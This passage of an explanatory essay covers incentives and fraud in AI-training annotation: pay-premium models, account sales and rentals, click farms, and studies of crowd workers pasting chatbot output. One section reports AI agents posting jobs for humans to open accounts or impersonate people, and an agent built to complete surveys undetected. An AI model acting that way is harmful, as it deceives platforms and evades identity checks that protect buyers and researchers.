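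Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, apply similar reasoning to employees. Firing is no punishment if the worker can get an equally good job the same day. One employer can solve this by paying more than the others, but if they all raise pay, the advantage disappears and only the risk of unemployment deters workers from slacking off. Similarly, an annotator banned by one vendor loses little if they can join another the next day at the same rate, however high that rate is.

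These conclusions depend on strong assumptions. Klein and Leffler assume that customers know which firm they are dealing with, share news of cheating at no cost and never forget it. They also assume that no court enforces the firm's promise, that managers don't value honesty for its own sake, that a firm that cheats cannot reopen in the same industry under another name, and that nobody knows in advance when an honest firm will stop trading. Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that workers are identical and make either full effort or none, and that the employer catches shirkers at a steady rate and never mistakes an honest worker for one.

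### A worked example

A simple version for annotation uses four quantities. Let r be the worker's hourly pay above the cost of effort and the next best option, and let s be what the worker saves by cheating for an hour. Let d be the chance per hour that the platform catches a cheating worker and closes the account. The discount factor, D, is the present value of a dollar expected an hour from now, taking into account the chance that the work continues.

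An honest worker expects to earn r in each future hour. Those hours count for D, D², D³ and so on, so together they are worth rD/(1 − D). Cheating for an hour gains s but puts that sum at risk with probability d. Honesty pays when d × rD/(1 − D) is at least s, which means that

r ≥ s(1 − D)/(Dd).

A worker who plans to cheat every hour faces the same threshold.

If a worker saves $20 by cheating and the hourly discount factor D is 0.95, the premium is about $5 an hour when the chance of detection is 20 percent, $21 when it is 5 percent and $105 when it is 1 percent. That discount factor is quite low for an hour, since it implies that the worker expects only about 19 more hours of work. The premium is much smaller on longer jobs.

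| Expected future hours | D | Premium at 20% detection | Premium at 5% detection | Premium at 1% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.95 | $5.26 | $21.05 | $105.26 |
| 99 | 0.99 | $1.01 | $4.04 | $20.20 |
| 999 | 0.999 | $0.10 | $0.40 | $2.00 |

The formula matches Shapiro's result for quality that buyers detect only some of the time. Shapiro and Stiglitz's condition for employees has the same form, but uses the interest rate plus the rate at which jobs end instead of (1 − D)/D.

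In every row, the future premiums have to be worth s/d in total, which is $100, $400 or $2,000 depending on the chance of detection. The hourly premium is higher on a short project because that total is spread over fewer hours.

High pay does not always include a high premium. A lawyer who earns $400 an hour from a vendor and could earn the same elsewhere has no financial reason to protect the account. A generalist who is paid $50 an hour, and whose effort and next best option are together worth $25, loses a $25 premium for each hour of future work they lose.

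### What AI does to the premium

AI raises s, the saving from cheating, most for writing tasks. A worker who wanted to fake an ideal chatbot reply once had to write something plausible or find text to copy, but a chatbot can now produce the reply in seconds. If the saving rises from $10 an hour to $20 and the chance of detection, d, falls from 20 percent to 5 percent, the premium on a 19-hour job rises eightfold, from $2.63 to $21.05. For simple comparisons, random clicking already saved nearly all the effort, so AI matters mainly by lowering d, because its answers look better than random ones.

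How much AI changes the required premium depends on how the worker uses it. A pharmacist who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen and warfarin but still reads both answers saves only part of the effort. Delegating the whole task would save all of it and free the hour for other paid work, so deterring it takes a larger premium. But using AI could be more likely to be detected than skimming if the model makes a recognisable mistake that few pharmacists would make. AI may also reduce what workers can earn elsewhere, which would make the account more valuable and the necessary raise smaller.

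When detection is poor, the buyer usually does better to spend on checking than on higher pay. On the 19-hour job, raising the chance of detection from 1 percent to 5 percent cuts the premium by $84 an hour, so the buyer saves money if the extra checks cost less than that. A vendor with Mercor's average markup would charge about $158 for a $105 premium, on top of the ordinary cost of the work. Klein and Leffler note that a premium can exceed what the extra quality is worth to the customer, who is then better off buying the minimum quality. For many comparisons, the minimum would be an answer straight from a model.

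### When the account can be sold

A worker with a valuable account can also sell it. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name that sums up their past performance. If customers cannot see a change of owner, there is always a market for names, and good sellers are never the only buyers of good names. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2002) shows that more able sellers cannot outbid less able ones. If customers expected only able sellers to own good names, they would pay sellers with those names more. Less able sellers would then want the names even more, because in the model they have worse prospects without one.

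Something similar can happen with annotation accounts, even if the buyer and seller are equally skilled. Suppose an account pays $30 an hour after the cost of effort and will provide about 19 more hours of work. Its owner could earn $25 an hour elsewhere, so the premium is $5 an hour and the account is worth $95 to them. Someone whose next best option is $5 an hour would gain $25 an hour, so the account is worth $475 to them. Both are better off if the owner sells it for $200.

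If the platform raises pay by $20 an hour, the owner's premium rises to $25, which is enough to prevent cheating when s is $20 and the chance of detection is 5 percent. The account is then worth $475 to the owner and $855 to the other person. The gap is still $380, so the owner still has a motive to sell the account, even though the raise has removed the motive to cheat.

Higher pay helps deter account sales only if the platform can detect the change of user. The buyer might lose the account at any time, while the seller gives up secure future pay. Before the raise, the platform needs about a 17 percent chance per hour of detecting the new user to make the sale unprofitable, but after the raise about 4 percent is enough. Pay and identity checks therefore reinforce each other. A buyer who plans to have an AI agent do the work would value the account even more, because running it takes almost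 no effort.

A worker about to retire has little to lose by cheating, but one who can sell a good record has a reason to protect it until the end. An earlier version of *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* argues that trade in names can sustain effort, but that the incentive may disappear if customers can see the sales. But Filipovich (2000) found that in several similar models, trade in names did not improve quality and could make it worse. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, found that sellers receive the full value of a good name when they sell it, but earn smaller premiums for good performance while they are working. If people value later income less than current income, trade makes everyone in their model worse off.

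Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, shows that names can keep their value even when customers see the sale, and that competent firms can then distinguish themselves. This result fits the open sale of an annotation company better than the hidden sale of a pharmacist's account, because the company's customers are paying for a service that a new owner may continue to provide. A buyer who asked for a verified pharmacist loses part of what they paid for as soon as someone else logs in, even if the prospect of selling the account gave the pharmacist a reason to work carefully.

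### Short projects, mistaken bans and spare accounts

Annotation projects can stop without much warning, as Katya's first one did after two days. A worker who expects only 16 more hours of work needs a premium of $25 an hour to stay honest at 5 percent detection. A vendor can lower that premium by reliably moving good workers to new projects, but an account that only keeps a worker in a queue is worth much less to them.

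Klein and Leffler point out that no premium can keep workers honest if they know when the work will end. If workers know that a project will end on Friday and nothing will follow, their accounts are worth nothing to them by Friday afternoon, and the platform should expect poor work then. The threat of losing that afternoon's work therefore gives workers no reason to be careful in the hour before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier hour. A vendor can keep the end uncertain, so that a premium can work, by offering some workers another project.

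Mistaken bans raise the premium because they make future work less valuable to honest workers and reduce the extra risk from cheating. Suppose a platform closes a cheat's account with 5 percent probability each hour and an honest worker's with 1 percent. On the 19-hour job, the required premium is $31, up from $21 with no mistaken bans. If the honest worker's risk is 2 percent, the premium is $48. If honest workers and cheats face the same risk, no premium is large enough to keep workers honest.

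Mistakes in the answer key may also discourage honest disagreement. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, discuss experts whose customers cannot easily tell good advice from bad, even afterwards. These experts may say what the customer expects instead of what they believe. A pharmacist who disagrees with a faulty answer key has the same temptation, and the more the account pays, the more the pharmacist loses by giving the correct answer.

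Spare accounts weaken the threat of a ban, because a banned worker loses at most the cost of getting an equivalent account. If a replacement costs $100, including the wait, a 5 percent chance of a ban means an expected loss of at most $5. That will not deter someone who saves $20 by cheating, however high the pay. Kummerfeld estimates that building up 5,000 approvals costs roughly $900. If a banned worker had to do that again, the expected loss would be $45 at a 5 percent chance of a ban, which would deter the same cheater, but $9 at a 1 percent chance, which would not.

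### Most people may not need the premium

Klein and Leffler leave out intrinsic honesty to isolate the effect of money, but many workers dislike cheating. If cheating for an hour would bother a worker as much as losing $15, the net gain from a $20 saving is only $5. The premium on the 19-hour job at 5 percent detection then falls from $21 to about $5, and a worker who would never cheat needs no premium.

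The buyer cannot tell which workers need the premium, so it has to pay everyone. A $21 premium costs $420 for each hour of cheating it prevents if five workers in 100 would otherwise cheat, and $42 if 50 would. At the 1 percent rate of ChatGPT assistance that Guntuku found, a general raise would be a very expensive deterrent, though expert annotators may behave differently. Higher pay may also attract dishonest applicants, so the platform would have to spend more on screening.

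### What happened when buyers paid more

Earlier research on Mechanical Turk mostly found that higher pay made workers do more tasks but not better ones. In a larger test, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, asked 1,000 workers to proofread an article with 20 spelling mistakes added to it. All workers accepted the task after seeing a base payment of 50 cents. Some then learned that they would get an extra $1 however well they did, and others that they would get the $1 only if they found at least 75 percent of the mistakes other workers had found. A control group heard nothing about a bonus.

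The two bonuses worked equally well. Workers offered either one found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than the control group. The conditional bonus cost less because the researchers did not have to pay it to everyone.

The experiment also varied the risk of losing the base payment. Half the workers in each group were told that they would receive it if they found just one mistake, and the first mistake appeared before the third line. Among workers with no bonus, this guarantee reduced the average number of mistakes found by 1.5. Ho and colleagues suggest that Mechanical Turk workers normally work harder because they worry about rejection. If so, approving poor work may reduce effort, since workers who notice the leniency may start to behave as if their payment were guaranteed.

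Fear of rejection doesn't explain everything, though. With the unconditional $1, the guarantee reduced the number of mistakes workers found by only 1.3, from a higher starting point. So even among workers whose base payment was nearly certain, those who got the extra dollar found about 1.5 more mistakes. Ho and colleagues found no sign that a pleasant surprise was responsible, because telling workers about the money before they accepted the task made no difference. Some workers may have thought that better pay deserved better work.

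Ye, You and Robert (2017), in *When Does More Money Work?*, looked for that sense of fairness. They paid 152 Mechanical Turk workers either 40 cents or $1 for about eight minutes' work. The tasks were to click a moving target for two minutes and to notice an instruction hidden in a paragraph. The better-paid workers rated the fairness of their pay at 3.59 out of 5, compared with 2.92 for the others. They concluded that perceived fairness linked pay to performance on the clicking task but not on the reading task.

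The direct results are less encouraging, as the better-paid group did no better overall. Pay correlated at −0.05 with the number of correct clicks and at −0.06 with following the hidden instruction. Ye and colleagues asked about fairness after the tasks, with statements such as "My payment is justified given my performance", so some people may have agreed because they had done well.

Differences between tasks explain some of the conflict. Ho and colleagues tried four tasks, and bonuses improved quality only on those where workers who spent longer did better. A buyer can run a small trial to check whether extra time helps before offering a bonus. Ho and colleagues also found that the bonus has to be large enough to notice, while the exact standard for earning it matters less. An earlier study they review offered 3 cents on top of 30 cents and found little effect. If the task is to compare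 answers about ibuprofen and warfarin, a bonus might persuade a pharmacist to read more carefully, but it would not give other workers the pharmacology knowledge they lack.

Neither experiment tested a quality-assuring premium like the one in the worked example, because the workers did one short task and had no long-term position to lose. Both experiments also predate ChatGPT. A worker could now earn the proofreading bonus by pasting the article into a chatbot, so a bonus for correct answers can encourage AI use as well as effort.

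### Bonuses, deferred pay and deposits

For short projects, a conditional bonus has a clear advantage over a pay premium because it depends on current work, so it motivates even workers who do not expect to return. But the buyer has to be able to measure quality, and the worker has to believe that the buyer will measure it fairly. When results are hard to judge, buyers may have to rely on occasional checks and the threat of losing something worth more than a bonus.

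Deferred pay creates that larger stake by withholding part of the worker's earnings. At 5 percent detection, a worker who saves $20 by cheating needs $400 at risk. A platform that withholds $10 an hour reaches this after 40 hours, and the threat lasts until it releases the money, even if the project has a known end date. But the worker has almost nothing at stake in the first few hours, and a 16-hour project never gets beyond $160. Akerlof and Katz compared deferred pay with a pay premium for workers who cannot put up money of their own. They found that, in several simplified cases, paying a premium was cheaper for a firm than accepting shirking early in the contract.

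A deposit puts the full $400 at risk from the first hour, and the buyer pays no premium. However, a worker earning the median Mechanical Turk wage of $2.54 an hour would need about 157 hours to earn the deposit. Shapiro and Stiglitz also warn that an employer who keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to accuse honest workers of shirking. Deferred pay creates the same temptation, since the employer can dismiss workers just before their pay is due. Concern for their reputation restrains employers only partly, because applicants rarely know whether past dismissals were fair.

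If forfeited deposits went to a charity, the platform would no longer profit from false accusations, but it could still make them by mistake. Workers could also still sell their accounts, because the buyer can add the deposit to the price. Deposits are most likely to shut out honest workers with little money, who often have the fewest alternatives and therefore the most reason to look after an account.

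## Selling, renting and sharing trusted accounts

Sellers advertise trusted accounts on social media. A Business Insider investigation, quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, found at least 100 Facebook groups illicitly selling access to real and fake accounts for AI training work. After Business Insider alerted Meta, Facebook's owner, Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content, so most of the groups seem to have stayed up, at least at first. Sellers also advertised on WhatsApp and Telegram, although the main AI training companies ban the resale of accounts.

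Drivers and couriers trade accounts too. Fortune (2025) reported on Facebook groups dealing in Uber and DoorDash accounts, some with names that made their purpose obvious. A passenger can compare the driver with the photograph in the app, but a buyer of annotation sees only the work.

### Five arrangements

In an account transfer, someone other than the verified owner does the work. The table lists four kinds of transfer and also covers sham sales, in which no account changes hands.

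| Arrangement | What the gate verified | What it no longer guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Outright sale | The first owner's identity, skill and record | That any of these describe the current user |
| Rental for a share of earnings | The owner's identity, and the skill of whoever took the test | That the owner does the work |
| Sharing within a family or team | One member's identity, and the skill of whoever took the test | That the verified member answered a given item |
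| Account opened with a borrowed identity | A real person's documents, and the skill of whoever took the test | That the named person, or anyone in that country, does the work |
| Sham sale | The real owner's identity and skill, if the account exists | Nothing changes, because the seller never hands over an account |

In a rental, the owner keeps the identity documents and payment account, so they can often step in if the platform asks to see the verified person again. The person doing the work, known as a tasker, may also have taken the qualification test. If so, the pass is good evidence of the tasker's skill but not of the owner's.

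An account opened with a borrowed identity can also have an accurate record. If the same person took the test and did every task, the test score and approval rate are correct for that person, although the name, country and any degree on file belong to someone else. The mismatch may not matter to a buyer who wants photographs labelled, but it matters a great deal to one who asked for a licensed pharmacist.

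When people share an account, its average accuracy is misleading. Suppose a pharmacist who is 95 percent accurate answers 60 percent of an account's items, and the pharmacist's brother, who is 60 percent accurate, answers the rest. The account is 81 percent accurate overall, which might satisfy the buyer. But the brother does little better than guessing on 40 percent of the items, and the buyer can't tell which ones. In a survey, the age, income and politics recorded for one respondent could come from three different people.

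### What undercover reporters were offered

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes two undercover tests by the reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers. In the first, they posed as "Bartolome", who had a Spanish phone number and residency, and joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. "Felix", who had a Kenyan number, wanted someone in Spain to help him open an account on Outlier, Scale AI's platform. Felix began the application with Bartolome's details, and the confirmation message arrived on the Spanish phone. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID, so they did not learn whether Outlier would have caught the deception. Felix claimed to prepare ten such accounts for work every day.

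Bartolome also tried to buy an account. "Rehan" offered one for $70 that supposedly paid $35 an hour. Once he had the money, he asked for another $30 for an add-on, and then for $50 more. The reporters gave up after paying $100 and receiving no account.

Even the original price was suspicious, because a working account would earn $70 in two hours at that rate. Akerlof's lemons problem applies to stolen and borrowed accounts too, since buyers can't tell real offers from fake ones. If only one offer in ten were real, a buyer who knew this would pay no more than $70 for an account worth $700. Someone with a real account would then do better to rent it out. The tasker pays nothing in advance but still has to trust the owner to pass on the money.

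For the second test, the reporters posed as "Tudor", a Romanian who offered 40 percent of an account's earnings to anyone willing to do the work. One man in India instead offered Tudor access to an Indian Outlier account for $25. The six other people Tudor spoke to were all from Kenya, and the taskers among them said they could get around Outlier's location checks.

One of them, Victor, offered to do maths, chemistry and biology. He showed the reporters a Canadian account he said he had used the week before, and said its owner gave him 50 percent. Jonathan, who specialised in maths problems, had images from an Italian account. Mugo offered a team of taskers but had no accounts for them, because Outlier had blocked 40 of his for reasons he could not work out.

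Mugo's complaint suggests that Outlier catches some transferred accounts, but he is the only source for the figure of 40. He also claimed to be a project lead at Remotasks, Outlier's sister company, which had left Kenya in March 2024. An American student who worked for Outlier in Germany told the reporters that the company had begun banning significantly more people.

The reporters asked Outlier whether it could be sure the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. Outlier did not answer directly, but a spokesperson said that all contributors must pass identity verification before they can work, and that the company also monitors behaviour, looks for fraud and deactivates accounts where necessary. Identity verification at sign-up would not have exposed Victor if the Canadian owner was a real person with genuine documents.

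### The bots that were people

People were trading accounts before today's chatbots existed. Mechanical Turk asked people who signed up as US residents for bank and tax details. Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, point out that a worker's relative in the United States could open the account instead, or a US resident could sell one. Moss, Litman and Robinson, in *Data Quality*, describe social media conversations showing that people in India and other countries were buying access to accounts created by Americans. One Reddit guide advertised $400 or more a month to owners who rented their accounts to someone abroad and split the revenue.

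In the summer of 2018, researchers using Mechanical Turk suddenly began to receive gibberish. Groups of submissions appeared to come from the same unlikely place, such as a lake in Kansas. Many researchers blamed bots, and the press repeated the theory.

Moss recalls in *A Front Row Seat to the Data Quality Crisis in Online Research* that CloudResearch compared workers who connected through about 60 suspicious locations with everyone else. The suspicious group gave bad data on every measure. All of them passed the tests for bots, but almost all failed questions about American culture. One of these questions showed a picture of an eggplant, which people in India often call a brinjal.

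In *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026) conclude from four studies spanning five years that most of the bad data in online panels came from fraudulent users outside the United States. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that when workers with a history of poor data saw pictures of objects whose names differ between American and Indian English, 96 percent gave the Indian names. These workers also guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, a well-known human bias that a script choosing answers at random would not show.

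The team then invited suspicious participants to video interviews. Moss expected to talk to one person, but saw several men working at computers in a dimly lit room. He excluded that participant, but the same men appeared in another interview the next day. They evidently had access to more than one account. A group that completes surveys for money like this is known as a click farm. CloudResearch later conducted hundreds of interviews, and many of the people it spoke to worked alone. One said that several members of the household shared an account and saw nothing wrong with it.

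CloudResearch sells protection against this kind of fraud, but Kennedy and colleagues, mostly university political scientists, also found little sign of bots. They re-examined 37 of their own studies, with 24,610 respondents in total. All the studies had required a US location and an approval rate of at least 95 percent. In the summer and autumn of 2018, about 20 percent of respondents were abroad or hiding their location. The share was already above 15 percent in April 2015. These figures don't measure account transfers, because some Americans travel or hide their location for privacy, and an American who rents an account from a neighbour would not be counted.

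Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 576 people in August 2018 and found that 96 were abroad or hiding their location. In this group, 26 percent failed at least one of five quality checks, compared with 2.8 percent of respondents who showed no sign of either. Nearly three quarters of the suspicious group therefore gave answers that looked acceptable.

Many of those answers were still useless for a study of Americans. Party and political ideology correlated at 0.86 among ordinary respondents, but only at 0.45 among those hiding their location. They also spent an average of 135 seconds on four questions about US politics, while ordinary respondents averaged 30, so many of them probably looked up the answers. In an experiment within the survey, including everyone who was abroad or hiding their location made the measured effects about 13 percent smaller.

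Some platforms may have taken part in the fraud. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New Hampshire accused two market research panels of deliberately giving foreign click farms surveys that were meant for Americans. Moss and colleagues report that the alleged fraud cost customers more than $10 million.

### Spam in an expert project

The best-documented case of failed screening in AI training involves Scale AI's work for Google. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore summarises internal records that Inc. magazine obtained about Bulba Experts, a programme that was supposed to employ authorities in relevant fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with what the records called spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

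A former Remotasks manager told Inc. that clients required workers on some projects to have particular degrees, but nobody checked. The manager also said the team that assigned workers once sent over 800 spammers, who spammed every task. Former contractors said many spammers still got paid, and some who were caught came back by disguising their location. Scale told supervisors to use an AI-text detector, and its memos called for refusing or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela.

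A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that its story was full of inaccuracies. The company said the documents showed it had clear safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. The published extracts don't show how much of the spam reached Google, so readers can't tell from them how well those safeguards worked.

They also don't show how many of the spammers were using someone else's account. If Scale never checked degrees, an unqualified person could join an expert project under their own name. The AI-generated text is evidence that workers used AI, and perhaps that some did no thinking of their own, but not that software was running the accounts.

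### Why a Canadian account is worth renting

Outlier hires people around the world and pays the customary rate in each country, according to AlgorithmWatch. AFP reports that most data labellers live in low-wage countries, and that pay is much higher in America and Europe. These pay differences can easily make an account worth more to someone else than to its owner.

Suppose a Canadian account pays $35 an hour and a Kenyan account pays $7 for the same work. At Tudor's 40 percent, a Kenyan tasker would earn $14 an hour on the Canadian account, twice the local rate, and the owner would get $21 without working. The owner could earn the full $35 by doing the work, so renting pays better only if the owner can earn more than $14 from something else in the same hour. A qualified pharmacist almost certainly can, so the owners with the best credentials may have the most to gain from renting, leaving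 aside the risk of a ban.

A platform could weaken the motive to rent accounts by paying Kenyans more. If account owners take half the earnings, as Victor's did, a tasker gains nothing from renting once the local rate is at least half the Canadian one. But an owner who does no work might settle for 20 percent, and the local rate would then have to reach 80 percent of the Canadian one.

Workers in excluded countries may have no legitimate local rate to raise. *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle* (Ukoh, 2026) describes Nigerians who quietly got around Outlier's location limits for months. Then TikTok creators published guides and showed off their earnings, and thousands of new accounts appeared. Outlier began demanding government ID, which shut out long-standing annotators as well as newcomers. Ukoh blames the TikTok creators and gives no figures from Outlier, but Ukoh's description suggests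 that a record of good work did not protect a worker in an excluded country.

Some of the people shut out this way are probably very good at the work. Joan Kinyua, a Kenyan who has done digital work for more than eight years, told Tech-ish (2025) that even an annotator with a PhD "gets paid like everybody else". A country filter would exclude a mathematician because she lives in Kenya, even if it admitted careless workers in Canada. If the task is to check a proof, the developer may get better answers from a tasker like Jonathan than from the verified owner of the account.

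The rental also wastes the developer's money. If a platform hired the $14 tasker directly for $20 an hour, the tasker would earn $6 more an hour and the platform would save $15. The platform would have to spend some of that saving on checking foreign qualifications, and some projects need people who live in a particular country. But for mathematics or programming, a platform that has trouble with rented accounts should consider hiring the people who rent them.

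Rented accounts are still not safe to rely on. A developer who has shared confidential material can't know who has seen it, and a tasker who leaks it may be impossible to find. The developer also can't judge a tasker's competence from the account owner's credentials. Victor said poor work got many accounts suspended, so taskers have some reason to be careful, but he was advertising his services at the time. We don't know how good the average tasker is.

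### Software that hires people to open accounts

AI agents can now pay people to do things that the agents can't do themselves. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) studied RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace launched for that purpose in February 2026. It found that 99 of the 303 jobs visible on February 20 had come through channels designed for software. Some posters showed further signs of automation, including one who published 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. But people can also use these channels, so the 99 jobs did not necessarily come from AI agents acting on their own.

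Eight of the 303 jobs were to create accounts for someone else. One offered $12 to $15 for a Gmail account with a linked phone service, was open to up to 100 workers and received 87 applications. Another offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform. Mehta and Deshkumar treat the account-creation jobs posted by software as evidence of people using automation for fraud, rather than of agents pursuing their own plans. Few of these accounts may have been created, since the site had filled less than 3 percent of its worker places overall.

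The same method could supply an annotation account, although none of the eight jobs asked for one. If a verified account cost $150 and earned $35 an hour, whoever controlled it would recover the $150 in less than five hours, ignoring the cost of running the AI. Mehta and Deshkumar also found four jobs that involved impersonating someone else professionally. One offered $60 an hour for a native English speaker to take another person's place in job interviews and daily team meetings. Such a stand-in might also pass an expert vendor's interview.

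### Who, or what, uses a traded account

We know almost nothing about how many traded accounts are run by software. Investigations of account trading found people offering accounts and people offering to work on them, but did not observe the work itself. Studies that look for AI agents, such as the tests that 6 to 41 percent of survey participants failed, did not establish whether the accounts had changed hands.

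There is better evidence that people using someone else's account get help from AI. Moss's *AI and the Future of Survey Fraud* describes how click-farm workers adopted chatbots to answer open-ended questions, which had previously exposed their weak English. CloudResearch saw people copy a question, leave the survey and return to paste an answer, and some admitted using AI. A person was still operating the account, even if AI wrote most of the answer.

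Researchers disagree about how soon full delegation will become common. Sean Westwood, who built an AI agent that could complete surveys undetected, told the Association for Psychological Science that people selling accounts overseas could have similar tools. He still thought that humans rushing for the money were probably the most common source of fraud. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, replied that getting an agent through one's own survey is much easier than getting it through a commercial platform's defences. Jaffe and colleagues' studies ended in 2023, so they can't show whether the people in those rooms have since handed their accounts to AI agents. Repeating the video interviews with people using accounts that platforms now suspect have changed hands would help answer this.

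## Trusted workers who use AI to do the work

A verified worker can control an account and still let AI do some or all of the work. A pharmacist who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen and warfarin on one difficult item is getting occasional assistance. One who copies every pair of answers into a chatbot and clicks the one it recommends is pasting routinely. In full delegation, an AI agent does the whole job. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) note in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that these kinds of use have no sharp boundaries between them. Even so, a figure for one is a poor guide to the others.

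### Summaries that chatbots wrote

Early estimates of AI use by crowd workers came from a task that suits chatbots unusually well. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words. They trained a classifier on human-written summaries from an older study and on summaries ChatGPT produced from the same instructions. The classifier labelled 21 of 46 new summaries (46 percent) as AI-written at a probability threshold of 50 percent, and 15 (33 percent) at a threshold of 98 percent. Because the sample was small, the confidence intervals were wide, with a lower bound of 20 percent at the stricter threshold and an upper bound of 61 percent at the looser one.

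The classifier did not use keystrokes, so the researchers could use them to check its labels. Workers typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and at the stricter setting the classifier labelled all five as human. It also labelled 26 of the 41 summaries with pasted text as human. Many workers had simply pasted phrases from the abstract.

Four to six weeks later, a larger team gave the task to 161 workers on Prolific. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025) estimates AI use among them at 33 to 35 percent. The team then tested ways to prevent it in an experiment with 720 workers. The estimate was 27.6 percent without any countermeasure. It fell to 15.9 percent when the researchers asked workers directly not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. Asking workers to summarise "in your own words" made little difference.

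Only 11 of the 31 workers whom the most reliable signs identified as AI users admitted it, so admissions were a poor guide to who had used AI. The suspect summaries kept 40 percent of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31 percent for the human ones, but were more similar to one another. A buyer who judged each summary separately might well have preferred the AI's.

These figures, all from 2023, measure pasting on a task that the researchers chose because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. They don't measure how often the same workers used AI on other tasks.

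### One submission in a hundred

Chat records give a much lower figure for ordinary research work. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The same workers later shared their Prolific records, which covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. In 12,564 of these, the worker had messaged ChatGPT between the start and end of the submission. The researchers then used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied or materially shaped an answer. It classified 7,100 submissions this way, or 1 percent of the total (confidence interval 0.7 to 1.3 percent).

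Yet 68 percent of the workers had received such help at least once. Both figures can be true because the average worker made about 1,750 submissions, and a worker needed only one assisted submission to be counted. Only 13.5 percent of workers had help on at least 2 percent of their submissions.

The 21 heaviest users, 5 percent of the group, accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions. Without them, 0.4 percent of submissions would have been assisted. These figures imply that the 21 used ChatGPT on roughly 5 or 6 percent of their own submissions, so on average even they seem to have done most of their work without it. In 40 percent of the assisted submissions, the worker sent ChatGPT just one message.

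More than half of the submissions that workers completed with ChatGPT's help involved subjective answers such as preferences and evaluations, and about half involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Comparing two chatbot replies involves both an evaluation and a choice. Prolific's optional detector for AI answers covers only open-ended questions, so it would miss AI use in such comparisons.

Buyers approved 99.6 percent of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7 percent of the rest. In 61 cases, the chat contained the study's instruction not to use AI. One worker returned the submission without a payment decision, and buyers approved the other 60, presumably without knowing that the workers had used AI. Because buyers approved assisted and unassisted work at nearly the same rate, a near-perfect approval rate is almost no evidence that a worker avoids AI.

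The true rate could be higher. About three quarters of the workers also used another chatbot more than once a month, and the researchers did not see those conversations. If workers got as much help from other chatbots as from ChatGPT, and on different submissions, the rate would be 2 percent. The researchers also could not see the final answers, so they don't know how much of ChatGPT's output workers submitted.

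The study's reliance on volunteers is a bigger worry. Of 2,884 eligible people, 767 donated a ChatGPT history, and 425 of those later shared their Prolific records. People who stopped after the first donation used ChatGPT about as much as those who continued, which suggests the second step introduced little bias. That comparison doesn't cover the 2,117 who never donated a history, and people who routinely paste in ChatGPT's answers have an obvious reason not to donate, which could make the study's estimate too low. The study also left out people who rarely use ChatGPT, which would make the estimate too high for Prolific as a whole.

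For expert annotation, the 1 percent figure is probably too low. Workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid submissions, and the main analysis left out anything that took more than two hours. The rubric projects that Dzieza described took several hours per task and were mostly writing. But expert contractors may have more to lose if a vendor catches them, so a higher rate is only a reasonable guess.

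### The same cut-off on two platforms

An approval-rate requirement can admit very different groups of people. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports on a five-minute survey about drones, which 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk took in July and August 2025. All of them lived in the United States and had an approval rate above 98 percent. The researchers flagged people who copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted at least once for every open question, or who admitted using AI.

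They flagged four people (8 percent) in the Prolific group and 41 (83.7 percent) in the Mechanical Turk group. The samples are small, so the Prolific rate could plausibly be from 2 to 19 percent and the Mechanical Turk rate from 70 to 93 percent, but the two ranges are far apart.

Nobody knew for certain who had used AI, but some answers hinted at it. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 people flagged in the main groups named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other 153. People who were not flagged more often chose a friend or relative.

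Sixty-seven percent of the flagged participants correctly answered a multiple-choice question about a paragraph they had just been shown, compared with 91 percent of the others. Because leading chatbots answered it correctly, many of the flagged participants had probably used AI only for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading. A buyer who checked only the written answers would have missed this inattention.

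Some people in the Mechanical Turk group may have been using someone else's account. About 41 percent of the group had closely related internet addresses, while nobody in the Prolific group did. Such clusters can come from a click farm or from one person with several accounts, so the 83.7 percent may partly reflect accounts that changed hands rather than trusted owners cutting corners.

Xu and Malkin also blocked copying and pasting for another 51 workers on Mechanical Turk. They estimated that at least 27.5 percent of this group still used AI. The block did not make the workers careful either, as 29 percent gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. On Prolific, the share of workers flagged for using AI fell from 8 percent to zero when workers were asked to avoid AI and promised to do so, but this is a difference of four people and could easily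 be chance.

### What each estimate counts

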